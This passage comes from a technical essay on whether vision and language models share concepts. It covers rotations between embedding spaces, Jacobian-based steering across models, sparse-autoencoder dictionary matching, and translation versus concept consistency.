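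The small encoder's lead over Qwen depends on its data. The model that wrote the captions uses CLIP to process the images, so the captions contain information from CLIP's training on images paired with text. In a comparison without such captions, where the good views were the web text and a paraphrase of it, the score was 0.060 instead of 0.107. Grouping texts by image also gives the encoder information about which texts belong to the same scene. The comparison with the two other small models is better controlled because all three were trained on identical texts. It suggests that agreement between images and text depends heavily on what a model is trained to treat as equivalent, not just on its size. Even at the best score, fewer than two in ten neighbors are shared, in a sparse collection.

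### Fitting a rotation, or finding one without pairs

The third sense of "shared" requires a map between the two spaces. Balestriero and LeCun fitted a rotation from DINOv2 to their text encoder on 30,000 captioned photographs from Flickr. When they used it to search 1,000 new captions, the right caption ranked first for 46% of photographs. The same procedure gave 49% for CLIP's text encoder and 24% for a small Qwen model.

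They also compared the rotation with freer maps. They trained a decoder to turn text vectors back into captions, then gave it DINOv2's vectors for images after mapping them into the text space. The table gives CIDEr, a score for how closely the captions match those written by people. All three maps were fitted on Flickr pairs:

| Map | Flickr | COCO |
|---|---|---|
| Rotation | 0.504 | 0.802 |
| Any linear map | 0.531 | 0.635 |
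| Small neural network | 0.498 | 0.585 |

The unrestricted linear map is slightly better on Flickr but much worse on COCO, apparently because its extra freedom let it fit peculiarities of the Flickr photographs. This illustrates why a good fit from a freer map is weaker evidence that two spaces are similar. The result is also some evidence that these two spaces resemble each other up to a rotation.

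The pairs used to find the rotation could have created the agreement. To test this, Balestriero and LeCun applied a method from Schnaus and colleagues that finds the rotation without pairs. It takes images from one half of COCO and captions from the other half, matches clusters of images with clusters of captions by their relative positions, and refines the result. They tested the rotation on about 40,500 new pairs by measuring the fraction of candidates closer than the true match, where 0 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. Both their text encoder and the language model Qwen3 8B scored 0.018.

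The Qwen result is especially informative because Qwen learned from ordinary text and the method had no information about which caption belonged to which image. The agreement with DINOv2 must already have been in the two models, although using COCO for both sides helped by giving the images and captions the same mix of scenes. The agreement is again coarse, since about 730 of the 40,500 candidates (1.8%) were closer than the right one. The small model trained on next-word prediction did much worse, with an average of 0.287.

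### Why interventions are stronger evidence

All these results are correlations between activations. In *The Concept of Representation in ML*, Landau and Keren (2026) argue that such correlations can't establish what a model represents. They draw on a problem raised by the philosopher Jerry Fodor. Suppose a brain state occurs whenever a person sees a dog, but also when they see a horse in poor light. Its causes alone don't determine whether the state represents a dog and is sometimes mistaken, or represents "a dog or a poorly lit horse". Many philosophers answer that its content depends on how the rest of the system uses it. By this standard, two models share a concept only if it has a similar role in both.

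An intervention would expose the false link between snow and skiing, which a map fitted on pairs would reproduce. The intervention also shows that the later layers respond to the direction, whereas a correlation could come from information that the network carries but never uses.

### Carrying a word from one model into another

Murphy and Brostow, whose rotated vector turned a dog into an elephant in a model's answer, built their whole comparison on effects of this kind. They give each word t a vector at a chosen layer of a language model, as follows:

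- At the end of the network, the score for word t is essentially the inner product of the final activation with a fixed vector u_t.
- The Jacobian J is a matrix that describes how a small change at the chosen layer alters the final activation. They average it over many texts and positions.
- The word's vector is v_t = Jᵀu_t. A small change δ at the chosen layer then raises the word's score by about v_t · δ.

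Suppose a change of (a, b) at the chosen layer becomes (2a + b, b) at the end of the network, and the final vector for "violin" is (1, 0). The score for "violin" then rises by 2a + b, so the word's vector at the chosen layer is (2, 1). A change in this direction raises the score more than any other change of the same length. The calculation is the same for an image classifier, except that the final vector belongs to a class instead of a word. Murphy and Brostow call the collection of vectors calculated this way the model's Jacobian space.

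A rotation R connects models A and B. It is fitted on words that both models have, after each model's average vector is subtracted, so that rotating A's vector v_t for a word brings it as close as possible to B's vector for the same word. Because the fit matches vectors by word, it needs no captioned images. R is then tested on words that were not used in the fit and do not share a stem with any that were.

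The rotation between language models from different families was fitted on 6,000 words and tested on 300. Pushing a model toward "violin" should also raise "cello" more than "tractor", so the test compared these side effects on 2,499 other words. In late layers, the side effects of a rotated vector had a correlation of 0.72 with those of the receiving model's own vector. The correlation was 0.78 for an unrestricted linear map and about 0 for a rotation fitted on shuffled words.

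Some of this common structure comes from the output vocabulary. The arrangement of word vectors in different model families had a CKA, corrected for width, of 0.78 in late layers. When Murphy and Brostow replaced the trained layers with random ones and kept only the trained output vectors, the CKA was still 0.57, so the trained layers account for only part of the agreement.

The tests with pictures used Qwen3-VL 2B, a small model that answers questions about images. Each test took the difference between a language model's vectors for a new object and for the object in the photograph, rotated it, and added it to the activations of the image patches. Across 24 pairs of objects and four source models, Qwen3-VL named the new object in 87% of tests, compared with 99% when using Qwen3-VL's own vectors. When the change was made to only one half of a picture with an object on each side, Qwen3-VL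 reported the new object in that half alone 92% of the time.

The model's answers about the object also changed. Murphy and Brostow asked questions that did not name the object, such as whether it had wheels. When the old and new objects called for different answers, 74% of the model's answers fitted the new object, compared with only 17% to 21% when the new word was written in the prompt instead. But adding the same vector difference to a plain gray image still made the model name the new object 26% of the time. Part of the effect is therefore to make the model more likely to say the word, regardless of what is in the picture.

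### An image classifier that never saw text

Qwen3-VL was trained on images and text together, which could explain why a text vector works in it. Murphy and Brostow therefore repeated the test with 19 Vision Transformers trained only to assign photographs to ImageNet's 1,000 numbered classes. They used the class names to fit a rotation on nearly 600 classes and tested it on 120 others. The fit excluded classes closely related to the test classes.

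Adding a language model's rotated vector to the image patches multiplied the odds of the intended class, relative to the other classes, by about 20. Conversely, a classifier's vector raised the odds of the class name in the language model by about as much. The average effect was positive for all 437 combinations of a classifier and a language model.

This is the best evidence that a vision model and a language model can share concepts in the fourth sense, a common effect on the output, when neither has learned from both kinds of data. The rotation also had to work on classes missing from its fit, which avoids the weakness of the stitching experiments. In those experiments, a connector that had seen examples of all ten classes learned to link colors with handwritten digits.

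The agreement is still partial. On a logarithmic scale, the rotated vectors had only 20% to 23% of the effect of the receiving model's own vectors, and an unrestricted linear map did slightly better. About two thirds of the rise in the classifiers went equally to related classes, so a rotated vector for "trombone" would mostly push a classifier toward wind instruments in general. The intended class rose more than all its relatives in 47% of tests, compared with 29% by chance.

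ImageNet's labels may also help. People chose the classes from a dictionary of English nouns, so training gives the classifier an output direction for each chosen noun, though it never learns their names. DINOv2 was trained without such labels. Murphy and Brostow trained a linear classifier on top of 14 frozen DINOv2 and DINOv3 models and compared the class vectors with those of language models. The overlap of ten nearest neighbors was 0.140, below the 0.174 they found when they gave the same networks random weights. DINOv2's ordinary activations had a higher overlap, 0.215.

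This gap matters because DINOv2 is in most of the shared dictionaries for vision. One explanation is that the later layers of DINOv2 never learned to produce class names, and adding a linear classifier afterwards doesn't change how they work. Learning without labels does not seem to be an obstacle by itself. V-JEPA 2, a video model whose encoder learned without labels, matched label-trained video models once it had a larger classifier with several layers. A rotation fitted on some actions then steered predictions for others in both directions.

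The method also has a more general limit, which is that it defines a word's vector by its effect on the output, and ordinary images may seldom move the activations in that direction. In Qwen3-VL, the word vectors shared a detectable arrangement with language models, but the average patch activations for different words did not. So two models can respond similarly to similar directions without having similar activations, and DINOv2 seems to be the opposite case.

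### Matching separately trained dictionaries

Post-hoc matching can test for common concepts more directly. The Rosetta Neurons paper matched single neurons across models, and Lee and colleagues matched image and text latents in CLIP. In 2024, Lan and colleagues trained separate SAEs on different language models, matched the latents by how strongly their activations correlated on the same text, and compared the arrangement of the matched dictionary vectors. They found significant similarities between models, which supports the first sense of "shared" and a weak form of the third.

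A later audit of SharedSAE by Ognev and colleagues found that matched latents from SAEs trained separately on different language models correlated little more than half as strongly as those from two SAEs trained on the same model. Different language models therefore agree a good deal without joint training, but clearly less than a single model agrees with itself.

*Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (Bangachev, Bresler and Polyanskiy, 2026) extends this to images and suggests that models converge because each object has a small set of attributes, and every model represents an object approximately as a sum of attribute directions. The directions and their strengths differ from model to model, but the list of attributes is the same. If this is right, sparse codes should agree more closely across models than the activations they come from.

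One study trained a separate TopK SAE with 16,384 latents on each of 30 kinds of vectors for COCO photographs and captions, taken from vision models, language models, text encoders and models like CLIP. It then measured how many of each item's ten nearest neighbors were the same for two models, using random samples of 1,000 items. The sparse codes usually shared more neighbors than the original activations did, especially between images and text. Most of the exceptions were pairs of models from the same modality.

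Sparse concepts may not account for all of this gain. Bangachev and colleagues dropped every latent that was active on more than 10% of the items, which probably removed part of what all of a model's activations share. Subtracting each model's average activation and rescaling, without any SAE, also raised the overlap for every pair of models. Comparing the sparse codes with activations adjusted this way would show how much the SAE contributes.

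Their second test measured co-firing. For two models, they searched for the renumbering of the latents that gave the highest correlation between the codes. They used the pairs of photographs and captions only for this search. As a baseline, they shuffled the items and repeated the search, so that the baseline also used the best renumbering. The real correlation exceeded the baseline by thousands of standard deviations. This rules out chance, and joint training can't have caused the correlation because the SAEs had no common loss. But with so many items the standard deviation is tiny, so the size of the gap doesn't show how many latents have a good partner.

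Bangachev and colleagues also found that language models and text encoders agree more about common words than about rare ones. The disagreement was roughly proportional to 1/√f, where f is a word's frequency. The error in a statistical estimate shrinks at the same rate as data is added. A model trained on few examples of a word has a noisy vector for it. This could partly explain why frequently used latents match so much better than rare ones in shared dictionaries, apart from any effect of the training objective.

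### Translation without common concepts

Dictionaries that agree in one sense may not agree in another, even when they come from the same models. *A Unifying Framework for Concept-Based Representational Similarity* (Dhimoila, Picard and colleagues, 2026) separates two goals. Translation, the second sense of "shared", means that one model's code gives the right activation when passed through the other model's decoder. Concept consistency means that both models have the same code for the same input. This is a stricter form of co-firing because the values must match too.

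In theory, the two are equivalent if every SAE reconstructs perfectly and no two codes decode to the same activation. Dictionaries with more latents than dimensions violate the second condition. To find out whether this matters, the researchers trained SAEs on the supervised ViT, DINOv2 and SigLIP with different losses. Their scores combine several tests, including whether removing a concept in one model has the expected effect after transfer to another:

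| Loss, in addition to reconstruction | Paired images | Translation | Concept consistency |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 0.14 | 0.00 |
| Translation | All | 0.73 | 0.22 |
| Concept consistency | All | 0.14 | 0.60 |
| Both | All | 0.73 | 0.62 |
| Both, matching only overall distributions | None | 0.14 | 0.00 |
| Both, with distributions also matched | 1 in 100 | 0.73 | 0.80 |
| Both, with distributions also matched | 1 in 1,000 | 0.60 | 0.54 |

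Nobody matched the latents before scoring the first row, so its zero doesn't mean that the models lack common concepts. In the next two rows, training for translation produces little concept consistency, and training for concept consistency doesn't improve translation over the baseline. A high cross-model R² is therefore poor evidence that latent 500 has the same meaning in both models.

The alignment scores reflect similarities that people can see. Dhimoila and colleagues showed volunteers the images that most activated a latent in one model, then asked which of two sets of images came from the matching latent in another model. Their odds of choosing correctly were 50% higher for latents with high alignment scores than for latents with low ones.

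A crosscoder scored 0.79 for concept consistency with its usual summed code, but 0.00 when each model's encoder produced a code alone. As with SPARC's common mask, most of the apparent agreement came from combining the sources before computing the code.

The last rows of the table help show whether the agreement comes from the pairs. The SAEs did at least as well when only one image in 100 was paired as when every image was. So the correspondence they learned must extend to unpaired images, which would be hard if the models organized those images in unrelated ways. This doesn't prove that the models share meanings, because a link between snow and skiing would extend to new images too.

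The SAEs failed completely without any pairs, although the rotation between DINOv2 and Qwen3 8B needed none. This is probably because an SAE has more freedom than a rotation. If dogs and cats are about equally common in the data, an SAE can swap their latents in one model and leave the overall distribution of codes almost unchanged. A rotation preserves every distance, so it can't swap dogs and cats without also changing where they lie relative to wolves, lions and everything else.
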